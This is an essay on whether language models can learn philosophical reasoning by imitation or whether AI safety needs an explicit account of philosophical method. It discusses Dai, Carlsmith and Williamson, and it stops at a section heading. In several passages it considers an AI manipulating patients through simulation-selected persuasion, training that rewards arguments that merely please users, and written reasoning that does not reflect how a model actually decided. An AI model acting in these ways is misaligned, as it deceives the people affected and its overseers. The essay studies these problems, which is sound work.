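# Can language models learn to do philosophy by imitation, or does AI safety need philosophical method made explicit?

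## What would it mean for imitation to replace formalization?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict and produce text from a very large body of human writing, including philosophy. People now give these models work that calls for judgement, and some of it raises unsettled philosophical questions. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, expect a model to learn good philosophical reasoning from human writing and further training. Others think somebody must first work out explicitly what good philosophical reasoning is.

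Suppose a health service asks an AI system to get more patients to take a blood-pressure drug. The system can simulate how each patient would respond to several thousand possible conversations, all using only true and relevant statements, and then choose one that ends in agreement. For one woman, that conversation starts with her father's stroke, moves on to her grandchildren, and ends with a full account of the side effects. The system's instructions forbid manipulation but do not define it, so the system has to judge whether this conversation is manipulative.

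Existing accounts of manipulation help only partly. Philosophers have described it as deception, pressure, or influence that bypasses a person's reason, but this conversation consists of reasons and contains no lies or threats. Unlike a doctor choosing her words carefully, the system first tries out thousands of versions on a model of the person. Those who wrote about doctors, salesmen and advertisers had little reason to say whether that matters. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that the way the system frames a question can steer the answer, so asking someone may not settle it either.

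### Metaphilosophy and formalization

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and what makes it succeed. Its most persistent advocate in AI safety is Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. His goal is to understand "doing philosophy" at least as well as people now understand doing mathematics or science. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, interviewed him for its podcast in June 2026, and one question was whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the future.

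Formalization means stating how philosophical reasoning works precisely enough to write it as an algorithm or to check it by rule. Mathematics shows that these are different achievements. A computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in standard logic, whether a proof exists. Philosophers have neither a rule for checking their reasoning nor an algorithm for producing it. According to Dai, a proof can settle a mathematical dispute, while possibly no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every philosophical one.

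One attempt to begin, AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, treats philosophical reasoning as a set of cognitive algorithms that people use to divide a subject into the right concepts, and proposes to start by formalizing those algorithms. Nobody has a program that implements them, but in the blood-pressure case, a finished one would take the many ways people influence one another as input and work out whether persuasion selected by simulation belongs with ordinary persuasion, with manipulation, or in a category of its own.

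### White boxes, black boxes and language models

Dai set out the choice between understanding philosophy and borrowing it in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). He was writing about an AI powerful enough to take over the universe and meant to make the best of it, which would need correct answers in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and much else. He saw three ways for its builders to deal with the fact that they lack those answers:

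- **Normative AI.** The builders solve the philosophical problems ahead of time and code in the solutions.
- **Black-box metaphilosophical AI.** The builders program the AI to use the minds of one or more human philosophers, without understanding what "doing philosophy" is.
- **White-box metaphilosophical AI.** The builders understand philosophy well enough to specify it as an algorithm, and code in the algorithm.

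Normative AI requires its builders to foresee every problem, and a list drawn up in advance would miss a case like the blood-pressure conversations. Dai's general objection to the black-box approach was that people find it hard to test or debug something they don't understand. He thought the white-box approach might be the most promising, though he saw no progress on it and little reason for optimism. Dai noted in 2013 that a real design might mix these approaches, and he has since said that one could imagine designs in between, whose builders use a partial understanding of philosophy to program an AI that learns from human philosophers.

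A language model sits near the black-box end of this range, because its developers cannot write down what good philosophy consists of and rely on people who could do some of it. The comparison is inexact, though. Dai's black box held philosophers' *minds*, and some of the discussion under his post concerned detailed computer emulations of human brains. A language model has only what philosophers wrote, and part of what changes their judgement may never be written down. Developers also build in a partial view of good reasoning when they choose examples and write grading instructions, which moves the model slightly towards the middle of the range.

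One of Dai's 2013 objections was that black-box designs seemed to need superhuman power before they could start on their philosophical problems, so nobody could test them safely beforehand. This doesn't apply to language models, since anyone can now put a philosophical question to a fairly weak one and read the reply. His general complaint still applies, because reading replies is a test only if the reader can tell good ones from bad, and a reader who finds a bad one still has to work out what went wrong.

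### How developers make a current model

Imitation here means training a model to predict or reproduce what people wrote, without telling it why the writing is good. The term describes the training and leaves open what capacities the model acquires. Some researchers credit language models with human-like capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching. Millière (2026) traces this dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

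Pretraining, the first stage of training, is imitation in its plainest form. Developers split a very large corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalizes it by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the corpus. Developers filter the corpus for quality, but the penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. A model that correctly predicts a philosopher's fallacy does as well on that passage as one that correctly predicts a sound inference.

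Everything after that is called post-training. Developers usually begin with a much smaller collection of requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models. The model still learns by predicting the text, so this is also imitation, but of writing that somebody selected.

Training on ratings changes the language model's target to what raters like, which may differ from anything that people wrote. People, or another AI model working from written instructions, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers often use these comparisons to train a separate scoring model. In the usual set-up, if the scoring model gives reply A the score *a* and reply B the score *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then train the language model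 to write replies that score highly.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes current training as predicting what a human would say or producing responses that people rate highly. That description leaves out rewards based on automatic checks. A question is checkable if a proof, an experiment or later events can test a proposed answer, and developers can often have a program grade the answers to such questions. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, the program compares each result with the known answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct results more likely. Those steps need not appear in any human text, so a model trained this way is no longer an imitator in any strict sense.

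Checked rewards are used together with written reasoning. A current model typically writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes at great length, trying an approach, finding a mistake and going back. When the reward depends on the final answer, the reasoning can take whatever form gets more answers right, even if a person wouldn't reason that way.

For the question about the blood-pressure conversations, pretraining gives the model what people have written about manipulation. Chosen examples and ratings give it a sense of which answers people approve of. Checked rewards give it nothing directly, because no program can check the answer. Habits the model acquired on mathematics and code might transfer to questions about manipulation, but how far they do has to be tested.

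People often run two questions together. The first, whether predicting philosophical text teaches a method of reasoning or only the appearance of one, concerns pretraining alone. The second, whether AI safety can do without an explicit account of philosophical method, concerns the whole training process. A finished model that reasons well about ethics may do so because of human ratings or practice on mathematics, in which case its success would be weak evidence about what pretraining taught it. Dai has raised the opposite possibility, that a model learns to do good philosophy in pretraining and training on human ratings then replaces it with arguments that look good to the user.

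### Production, assurance and correction

The claim that imitation could "replace" formalization is vague unless we specify which work it would take over. There are at least three jobs: production, which is coming up with good arguments; assurance, which is giving people grounds to trust an answer they cannot check; and correction, which is finding and repairing errors the system learned from its sources. A system can succeed at production and fail at the other two.

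As an example of production, suppose the health service asks its system for a memo on the planned conversations and gets one that a specialist in the ethics of influence would be glad to have written. The memo separates deception from pressure, considers the objection that every tactful doctor chooses her words, and concludes that the conversations are acceptable as long as patients can find out how the system selected them.

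The health service still doesn't know whether the conclusion is right. Perhaps the same system, given a slightly different request, would write an equally good memo for the opposite view. Waiting for results won't help much, because we would expect patients to take the drug and say they are pleased with their decision whether they were honestly persuaded or skilfully manipulated. The memo also lacks the usual signs of a trustworthy author. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that an expert human's authorship of a text is itself "evidence that the view is worth thinking about", and stronger evidence than a language model's authorship would be. He is defending the rejection of AI-written journal submissions, where a referee's time is at stake. A health service needs much more than evidence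 that a view deserves attention before it acts on a memo.

Correction can fail even when the memo is well argued and the system would give the same answer every time. Suppose that most of the literature assumes that true and relevant reasons cannot manipulate anybody. This would have been a fairly safe assumption when every persuader was human and could hold only one conversation at a time. The model learns the assumption from the texts, the raters share it, and nothing in training marks it as a mistake. A reply that challenged it might even lose points for seeming strange. The notes to another episode of Forethought's podcast mention the more general worry that selecting against moral reasoning that looks weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

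Formalization would not automatically do all three jobs either. A rule for checking arguments, like the rule for checking proofs, would provide some assurance but produce nothing by itself. If the rule were wrong, it would also certify the inherited errors.

### Where the disagreement lies

One position is that philosophical competence comes as a by-product of general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), supports it by analogy with evolution, which selected people for a general ability to reason rather than for true philosophical beliefs, yet still produced philosophical ability. The author treats this only as a serious possibility, because careful reasoning might just make a system's beliefs consistent without correcting its wrong starting points.

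Carlsmith holds a version of another position, that competence comes with deliberate training. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be *capable* of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, probably by default, but he thinks the main difficulty is getting them to reason that way. His proposals include training on examples from the best human philosophers and using AI assistance to evaluate reasoning that people could not judge alone.

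Dai argues that nobody can safely trust such a system without an explicit account of what philosophy is or should be. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he objects that human feedback is slow and expensive, that philosophy has no ultimate grounding one could trust, and that human evaluations may become unreliable when a superhuman system optimizes to satisfy them. He attributes much of this difficulty to the lack of an explicit account.

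These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they largely address different questions. The claim that models will be competent by default is about whether they can produce good philosophy, and Dai does not rule that out. In the 2013 post he allowed that being philosophical might be a natural attractor for any superintelligence, but saw no way to be confident of this ahead of time. In the 2019 post he gave some chance of success to a system that learns to evaluate arguments and then searches for the best ones, but again saw no basis for confidence. Better memos would therefore not answer him, because he wants a reason to believe them. Deliberate training provides that reason only if the people doing the training can tell when it has worked.

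Dai's alternative would come long after the health service has to decide about its blood-pressure campaign. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that defending people against AI-powered persuasion and manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take multiple decades or longer, judging by comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Elsewhere he sets a higher bar for disputes about values, where the solution would have to be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

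## Why might predicting philosophical text teach a method and not only a style?

If an explicit account of philosophy is decades away, the health service's system will have to judge its blood-pressure conversations using whatever it learned in training, and most of that training, measured by volume of text, was prediction. It isn't obvious that predicting words could teach reasoning, but the argument that it could starts from the penalty for wrong guesses.

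### The prediction loss and a stopped clock

For a whole text, the prediction loss adds up the penalty at every token:

L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

As before, p is the model's probability for the actual next token. Logarithms are to base 2, so loss is measured in bits. The model's probability for the whole text is the product of the probabilities for each token, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so L is also −log₂ of the whole text's probability, and lowering L by one bit doubles that probability.

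Arguments aren't part of this formula, but the preceding text sometimes contains one that a reader must follow to work out the next word.

Suppose a passage defines knowledge as justified true belief, so that a person knows something exactly when she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it. The passage then gives a Gettier case, a kind of counterexample that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. Timothy Williamson's *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* (2025) adapts one from Bertrand Russell. A woman reads the time off a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly 48 hours ago. The clock shows three, which is the correct time. Her belief is true, and it is justified because she has no reason to distrust the clock, yet the standard verdict is that she doesn't know the time. The passage then concludes, "So the three conditions are not ..."

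The next word is "sufficient". A definition's conditions aren't necessary if they exclude real cases, and they aren't sufficient if they admit false ones. The woman meets all three conditions but lacks knowledge, so they aren't sufficient. A predictor that keeps track of this might give "sufficient" a probability of 0.8, while one that relies on vocabulary might give it 0.2 and spread the rest over words like "necessary", "independent" and "met". (These numbers are illustrative, not measured.) The first predictor's loss on this word is −log₂ 0.8, about 0.32 bits, and the second's is −log₂ 0.2, about 2.32 bits, so following the argument reduces the loss by 2 bits.

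The example is a bit too easy. The Gettier literature is enormous, and a model could reach 0.8 just from having seen "not sufficient" follow other stories about stopped clocks. Suppose instead that the woman noticed that the second hand wasn't moving and went by the clock anyway. Almost every word of the story stays the same, but now she has no good reason for her belief, so the passage should go on to say that the case is harmless to the definition, which gives the right result. A model that relies on the famous version will give the wrong word a high probability and incur a higher loss. Tracking the argument lowers the loss in passages like this one, where the familiar words and the reasoning point to different continuations.

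Two bits is a small reduction in loss. If the loss on a 400-token passage averages 3 bits per token (again an illustrative figure), the total is 1,200 bits, and two bits is one part in 600. Learning spelling, grammar and topic reduces the loss far more, so we would expect a model to learn those first. But similar reductions are available wherever people reason in writing, including court judgments, proofs and forum quarrels as well as philosophy. Mathematically, the expected loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, given all the preceding text. A perfect predictor would therefore predict the words that depend on an argument as well as possible. Actual models fall well short of perfection, and we can't infer from the mathematics which words they will still get wrong.

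A good predictor also has to predict bad philosophy. If the passage comes from a muddled student essay, the mistaken "necessary" may be the better guess. A model that can continue both careful and muddled writing has probably learned something about the difference, but the loss doesn't favour the careful kind. So pretraining could teach the method as only one of many ways of writing that the model can imitate. Whether the finished model uses it would then depend on post-training.

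### Learning by apprenticeship

Philosophy students also learn without a formal account of the method. They read Plato, Descartes and journal articles, write essays, and have tutors point out mistakes such as a premise that assumes the conclusion. After some years a few of them do philosophy well, though most of those few couldn't explain how. The argument from apprenticeship takes this as evidence that examples and criticism are enough for a learner to become competent. A language model's training corpus contains more of both than any student could read, since it includes philosophical arguments and the reviews, replies and rejoinders that criticize them. The lack of a formal account is therefore not enough reason to expect the model to fail.

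Much of what Williamson says about philosophers supports this argument, though he doesn't make it about machines. He writes that philosophers are conscious of what they are doing, but that this doesn't make its nature transparent to them. In *Philosophy and Common Sense 3*, Williamson and Sunday-Grève (2022) debate whether philosophy needs a definition. Williamson answers that people start from undisputed examples, such as Plato's *Republic*, and extend the word "philosophy" to whatever is similar enough or responds to them. Mathematicians get by on recognising mathematics when they see it, and he thinks philosophers can perhaps do the same.

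Learning of this kind can carry over to cases that look quite different. Williamson used to open talks by saying that he avoided PowerPoint because his only attempt to use it had been a disaster. Later in the talk he admitted that he had never used it. Until then, his listeners had believed, truly and with good reason, that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation, but they hadn't known it, because they had inferred it from a lie. Somebody who has understood the clock example should be able to see that this is the same kind of case, even though there is no clock in the story. A model that has learned a method from its examples, and not only a style, should be able to do that too.

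The analogy has two weak points. First, students arrive with about eighteen years of experience of the world. Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, stresses that even long-forgotten experiences shape how accurately people apply words to imagined situations, and a model has to reconstruct whatever it needs of this from text. Second, a tutor criticizes the student's own essay, whereas in pretraining the model mostly reads criticism of other people's essays, and the only correction of its own output is the penalty on its next-token predictions. Human ratings come closer to a tutorial, but a rater can prefer one reply to another without explaining what is wrong with the rejected one.

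Even if the analogy holds, it is only about learning to produce philosophy. To the extent that we trust philosophers who learned by apprenticeship, we do so because other philosophers can judge their work.

### If philosophy is a science like the others

Apprenticeship would be less promising if philosophy called for a special faculty that text couldn't convey, but Williamson thinks it doesn't. In his lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?* (Royal Institute of Philosophy, 2025–26 series), he calls the belief that philosophy is unlike everything else a "somewhat narcissistic delusion". He counts any systematic, critical, evidence-based inquiry as a science. Mathematics and archival history qualify without running experiments, and he thinks philosophy does too.

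The methods Williamson has in mind are also used outside philosophy. One is abduction, which is arguing for a theory because a few simple principles explain many separate facts. Russell argued in 1907 that even the axioms of mathematics get their support this way. Another is building deliberately simplified models. Philosophers who study uncertainty often assume that a lottery buyer knows exactly how many tickets the organisers sold. No real buyer knows this, but the calculations would be unmanageable without the assumption. Williamson also thinks that judging a thought experiment such as the stopped clock uses the same ability as judging what would have happened if you had dropped the soup bowl.

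*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post of April 2026, argues that if philosophy is not exceptional, AI systems that can automate the natural and formal sciences can automate philosophy too. It also argues more directly that philosophy and these sciences largely share their methods, and that philosophical progress comes in small steps from thousands of researchers, so many copies of an AI could work on subproblems at once.

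Williamson's texts support the overlap of methods, with one qualification. In *Armchair Philosophy* he warns against expecting philosophy and the natural sciences to converge on a single method, because philosophy also has a lot in common with the foundations of mathematics. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson* he says philosophy is much closer to theoretical physics than to experimental physics, and calls it "still a very immature" science despite its age.

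The claim about small steps has weaker support. Williamson says that progress in philosophy, as in biology, consists mostly of better models and seldom of new laws, and that philosophers underrate their own progress because they look for laws. Even if he is right, a few gifted people might build most of the good models, in which case thousands of parallel copies of a middling AI would help much less than the post suggests.

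The post says, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. It quotes Dai's June 2023 remark that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both. A commenter adds that science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, and mathematics has logic and set theory, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. If philosophy is just another science, the commenter argues, somebody should explain why it lacks such a foundation.

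This objection is only half convincing. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so it can hardly have made models better at chemistry, and historians do good work without a formal account of history. But logic does help with training, because it lets a program check proofs, and checked proofs make excellent training rewards. The weak step in the post is therefore its inference from similar methods to similar training. A metaphysician and a theoretical physicist may well reason alike, but experiments can eventually prove the physicist wrong. If AI systems get good at science largely because of such checks, Williamson could be right about philosophy and automating it could still fail.

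If philosophers think with ordinary human abilities, as Williamson holds, they will also make ordinary human mistakes. He argues that people share a mental shortcut of rejecting "if A were so, B would not be so" once they have accepted "if A were so, B would be so". The shortcut nearly always works, but on his account it fails when A is impossible. He thinks this is why many able philosophers insist that "If there were a largest prime, it would make no difference to mathematics" is false, although standard theories count every such statement as true when its "if" part is impossible. Whether or not he is right, a model trained on philosophers' prose will learn to predict the rejection, because doing so lowers the loss.

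### If philosophy only clarifies language

All of this assumes that philosophers are trying to find things out, which Ludwig Wittgenstein denied. On a Wittgensteinian view, philosophical questions come from confusion about language, and the philosopher's job is to clear up the confusion, after which no question remains. Language models may already be close to the best humans at philosophy in this sense. People use them constantly to criticize and tidy up prose, increases in scale make them better at it, and developers have commercial reasons to keep scaling them up. An AI that excelled at this kind of philosophy would be something like a very good editor, helping people one at a time to clear up their confusions, and people would not ask it for theories, such as a theory of manipulation.

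In his exchange with Sunday-Grève, Williamson replies that the supposed clarifications usually turn out to be shaky philosophical arguments resting on dogmatic assumptions about meaning. The blood-pressure case suggests he has a point. A model could help the health service by distinguishing two senses of "manipulate", giving people bad reasons and choosing reasons for their effect. The service would be less confused, but it would still have to decide whether to hold the conversations. A model's claim that nothing remained to decide would itself be philosophical, and somebody would have to judge whether it was true.

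### The analogy with evolution

Evolution didn't select humans for philosophy, yet they can do some. Bentham's Bulldog bases the analogy with AI on things people seem to know but can't check, such as that stars go on existing after they pass beyond the visible universe, or that the world didn't come into being five minutes ago with the appearance of age. A more contentious example is that philosophers now know logical positivism to be false. AI developers will probably aim at clear thinking more directly than evolution did, so Bentham's Bulldog expects them to do at least as well. He estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to get important moral questions right.

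According to Williamson, animals that choose between options need to judge fairly reliably what would happen if they did one thing rather than another, and the ability to judge thought experiments is an "unintended by-product" of this. His account makes the analogy more plausible for humans because it identifies the useful ability that the philosophical one came from. But the analogy with pretraining is weak in one respect. An animal that misjudged a conditional could starve or fall, whereas a model in pretraining isn't penalized for being wrong about the world as long as it predicts the text correctly. Checked rewards are closer to natural selection in this respect than next-token prediction is, because they penalize wrong answers.

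Perhaps philosophy also needs something that evolution happened to give humans and that training does not give models. The essay considers whether only a conscious being could understand consciousness well enough to learn facts about it, or whether only a being that can suffer could see why suffering is bad. It answers that a model trained on human writing will probably absorb human intuitions about these things, and that if consciousness really is necessary, people should build conscious AIs to do this work. The first half of that answer again relies on imitation, because the model would get its intuitions from humans, who already had what was needed from evolution.

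The essay's most serious concession is that reasoning may bring only coherence, and a small example shows how much this gives away. Consider three claims:

1. True and relevant reasons cannot manipulate anybody.
2. The health service's conversations use only true and relevant reasons.
3. The conversations manipulate patients.

They can't all be true. The second is a stipulation of the case, so a careful reasoner will give up one of the other two. Someone who starts out surer of the general principle will conclude that the conversations are fine, while someone who starts out surer that something is wrong with them will drop the principle. Both end up in reflective equilibrium, where each person's principles agree with their own judgements about cases, but at least one of them is mistaken. More intelligence would get each of them there faster, but it wouldn't necessarily bring their views closer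 together.

The essay counters that the starting intuitions that make a system excellent in checkable fields might also serve it well in uncheckable ones, though it says this could go either way. Human history doesn't settle the matter, because people judge how well human philosophy has gone with the same faculties whose reliability is in question. The analogy does make it hard to maintain that a learner must train on philosophy itself to be any good at it, but it gives much less reason to think that the learner will end up with true beliefs.

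### Do models only match surface patterns?

In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system which learned by predicting tokens can do nothing but predict tokens. Many critics would say that a model that predicts text has learned only what arguments look like, and Millière and Buckner reply that this objection often rests on the fallacy. The inference ignores post-training. It also mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, as if people could only reproduce because evolution selected them for reproduction.

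A better version of the objection is that models can produce new sentences, but they succeed by interpolating between examples they have seen and become unreliable on cases outside those examples. The evidence is that small changes to a familiar problem can make performance collapse. Some of the failures that Millière and Buckner cite, such as models stumbling over whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current systems. But we still can't tell memory from understanding by looking at success on familiar material, whether in models or in students, which is why the clock story needed a variant.

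Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In the best-known experiment in the survey, K. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that simple classifiers could recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When researchers altered that activity to flip a square, the predicted moves changed to ones that would have been legal on the altered board, so the model was using this representation to make its predictions. Learning to predict the moves had led the model to represent the board state that explained them, which is what the argument from the prediction loss requires.

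Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to reasoning. They trained a model to follow chains of assignment in simple programs, such as working out what *c* is when *a* is 7, *b* is *a*, and *c* is *b*. Early in training the model relied on shallow shortcuts, but it later developed a general mechanism that traced the chain regardless of the variables and values in it. A rule that applies regardless of content is a reasonable minimum for a method, and the model acquired one from statistical learning alone.

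These results show that training on prediction can produce more than style, but not that it has done so in philosophy. Both experiments used small artificial worlds with exact rules. Even in that setting, other researchers concluded that the Othello model doesn't follow one consistent procedure and instead relies on many partly conflicting rules of thumb. Philosophical argument has no equivalent of the Othello board that researchers could compare with a model's internal state.

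The reasoning a model writes out may not show how it reached its answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes perform better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. This is tolerable in mathematics, where one can ignore the steps and check the answer, but a philosophical memo consists mostly of steps. If those steps didn't lead the model to its conclusion, a reader who finds them persuasive has learned something about the argument but little about the model's judgement.

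The most worrying result for philosophy is from G. Kim and colleagues (2025). They found that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms that doesn't depend on the subject matter, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. One such valid argument is "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly." Lampinen and colleagues (2024) compared models with humans and confirmed that humans show the same bias, so it doesn't prove that models can't reason. But a philosopher's most valuable arguments often have conclusions that sound false to everybody else. If nearly every text in the corpus assumes that people can't be manipulated with true reasons, a model might have the method it needs to see the problem with the blood-pressure conversations and still follow the familiar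 assumption.

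## What might the written record of philosophy leave out?

A philosopher may give up an assumption she has relied on for twenty years. Her readers can see the papers from before and after, but the change happened in her head, and she may not be able to describe it. Wei Dai's argument in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* against using machine learning to copy philosophers is mostly about such unrecorded thinking.

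### A machine that can always revise its answer

Dai compares philosophy to a "General Turing Machine", an idealized computer that can change what it has already printed and need never stop running. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined these machines in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). Such a machine solves a problem if its output settles permanently on the right answer after finitely many changes.

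One of Schmidhuber's examples is whether a given program will ever halt. Turing proved that no ordinary computation can answer this for every program, but a revising machine can. It prints 0, meaning "never halts", then runs the program and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. The output is wrong for a finite time at most, but someone who sees a 0 after a year can't tell whether it will ever change.

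A 1 from this machine is at least final, whereas philosophers can reopen any answer. A commenter under Dai's post gives the example of defining knowledge as justified true belief, which the commenter says stood for 2,300 years before Gettier's counterexamples. Historians dispute how widely philosophers held that definition, but someone inspecting philosophy's output in 1960 could easily have taken it for the final answer.

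Schmidhuber also proved that no such machine can determine, for every program, whether the program's output will eventually stop changing, even if the machine can revise its answer. If a tester could do this, someone could write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code. While the tester's current answer is "this will settle", the program keeps flipping its output between 0 and 1, and while the answer is "this won't settle", the program leaves its output unchanged. If the tester settles on the first answer, the program flips forever, and if it settles on the second, the program stops flipping, so the tester is wrong in both cases.

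This theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but someone may still be able to study one particular program and work out that it will settle. In philosophy's case, nobody has a description of the program to study. Dai's comparison is also generous to philosophy, because a revising machine that solves a problem eventually reaches the truth, while philosophers might keep changing their minds forever or settle on a mistake.

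Dai asks what people would do if a machine like this were their only means of solving some very important problems. Ideally they would work out how it operates and build copies. If they couldn't, they would protect it. For philosophy, that might mean stopping technological progress through global coordination, or having AIs take their goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual environment. They could also train a model on the machine's observable behaviour, roughly as developers do when they train language models on philosophical text.

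Dai sees two problems with training a copy. The original may have internal state that nobody can observe, which would make it very hard or impossible to copy. And people who don't understand the original have no good way of knowing whether the copy will reach the same answers. They can't compare final answers, because the original hasn't produced any they could recognise as final.

### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

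To make the difficulty more concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A:** proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **B:** evaluating the existing ones.
- **C:** updating a hidden state, based on past ideas and arguments, that changes how one does A and B.

The history of the stopped clock example shows how evaluating ideas and coming up with them are connected. Russell published his version in 1948, fifteen years before Gettier's paper, and hardly anybody saw it as a threat to the definition of knowledge. After 1963, philosophers read the same story as a counterexample and started inventing many more.

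Dai finds it plausible that machine learning could approximate B. Reviews, replies and textbooks contain many judgments of arguments, and developers can pay people for more. A standard search procedure could then look for the arguments that the learned evaluator scores highest. Dai worries that this discards A and C, which might lead to disaster in the long run. An evaluator trained on everything published up to 1962 would probably have scored the old definition of knowledge highly, and a search using that evaluator might have kept finding better defences of it.

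For A, Dai's concern is a shortage of training data. A published paper contains the idea that worked, but usually not the many that its author tried and discarded. Another commenter counters that philosophers propose answers all the time, typically just after finding a flaw in somebody else's. So there are plenty of proposals to learn from, and the shortage must be of good ones or of records of the process that led to them. Experts can test whether models come up with original ideas anyway by reading what they write.

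Dai says C is hard to learn because nobody can observe the hidden state. But a learner can sometimes infer a hidden state from its effects. The Othello model came to represent a board that was never in its input, because different boards allow different moves. C also affects what people write, since by definition it changes which ideas they propose and how they judge arguments. So a model could learn about C from text, if the text includes situations where different hidden states lead people to write different things.

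### Five counterexamples or ten

Suppose Ruth abandons a principle after five counterexamples and Ben after ten. Until then, they defend it in exactly the same words, whether the principle is that true and relevant reasons cannot manipulate anybody or something else. Both have taken part in many recorded debates, but each debate concerns a new principle, so the count starts again, and no debate contains more than four counterexamples.

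In every record, then, the speaker keeps the principle. Somebody who wants to know whether a set of records came from Ruth or from Ben can compare how probable each record is under the two rules:

P(record | gives up at five) / P(record | gives up at ten) = 1

With *n* independent records, the combined ratio is 1ⁿ, which is 1. If the two rules seemed equally likely at the start, they still seem equally likely after a million debates. Pretraining has the same difficulty, because a model that follows Ruth's rule assigns every word the same probability as a model that follows Ben's, so the two models have the same loss.

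A third rule, never giving up a principle, fits the records just as well and is simpler than the other two. So a model trained on these debates might be more dogmatic than anyone it learned from. What it does after seven counterexamples depends on how the training procedure fills gaps in the data, and the data give no reason to expect it to do what Ruth or Ben would.

The health service could easily run into this gap. In its simulated conversations, the system might find dozens of cases where giving someone true reasons seems to manipulate them, far more than a debate between people normally covers. The records don't settle whether the system should then give up the principle.

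The example is artificial because it removes the clues that real people would leave. After four counterexamples, Ruth might well admit that she was starting to doubt the principle while Ben was still cheerful, and a model could pick up on the difference. A single debate with seven counterexamples would also distinguish them, since Ruth would give up the principle and Ben would keep it. The number of records therefore matters much less than whether they include situations in which people like Ruth and Ben would act differently.

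The problem is worse if some of the counterexamples are never written down. Suppose Ruth always abandons a principle after five counterexamples. She reads two in journals and thinks of three more on a walk, but her published work mentions only the first two. A model trained on many papers like hers could learn that two counterexamples are enough. It would predict such papers well but abandon principles too easily, and training it on more of them would reinforce the mistake.

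### Do drafts and reasoning traces reveal the missing part?

Dai's argument allows a partial remedy, because he lets the copy learn from any of the machine's working notes that people can read. The equivalent for philosophers would include drafts, letters, notebooks, recorded seminars and forum threads. There seems to be no published test of whether training on such material teaches a model how philosophers change their minds, so what follows is a guess at how much it could help.

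Published changes of mind are the most direct evidence. In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He argued that she learns something new when she first sees red, so the physical facts can't be all the facts. He later rejected this conclusion and published his reasons. A model trained on his earlier and later writings has his opposite verdicts on the same argument and his explanation of the change.

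Such explanations are imperfect evidence of C. People write them afterwards, when the reasons that seem good to them may not be the ones that persuaded them at the time. Philosophers who lose interest in a view often publish nothing about the change. In many written arguments, nobody changes their mind. In the comments under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, people argue at length about Mary's room without either side giving way. A model can learn from this how each side defends its position, but very little about what would make anyone drop it. Much the same is true of the debates with at most four counterexamples.

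Some philosophical thinking may not happen in words. One commenter under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* reports knowing people who don't think in words, and says their own thinking contains only passing verbal fragments. Another tries to trace the origin of "I think, therefore I am" and can say little except that Descartes thought a lot and later distilled the result into a book. A more complete archive could include ideas that Descartes wrote down and crossed out, but it would still lack any he never put into words.

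The reasoning that current models write out before answering comes from the model, not from a philosopher, so it can't show how Ruth changes her mind. But it gives the model a place to keep track of objections and revise an earlier view, so a model may develop its own version of C. That version would be only partly visible, because the written steps may not be what led the model to its answer.

Models are easier to experiment on than philosophers, though. Developers can give the same model two counterexamples, then start again from scratch with five, seven or twenty, and record when it abandons the principle. They can't do this with Ruth, who would remember the earlier rounds. So they could measure the model's threshold quite precisely without knowing Ruth's. They would still have to answer the philosophical question of which threshold is right.

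### Testing the copy on reasoning it hasn't seen

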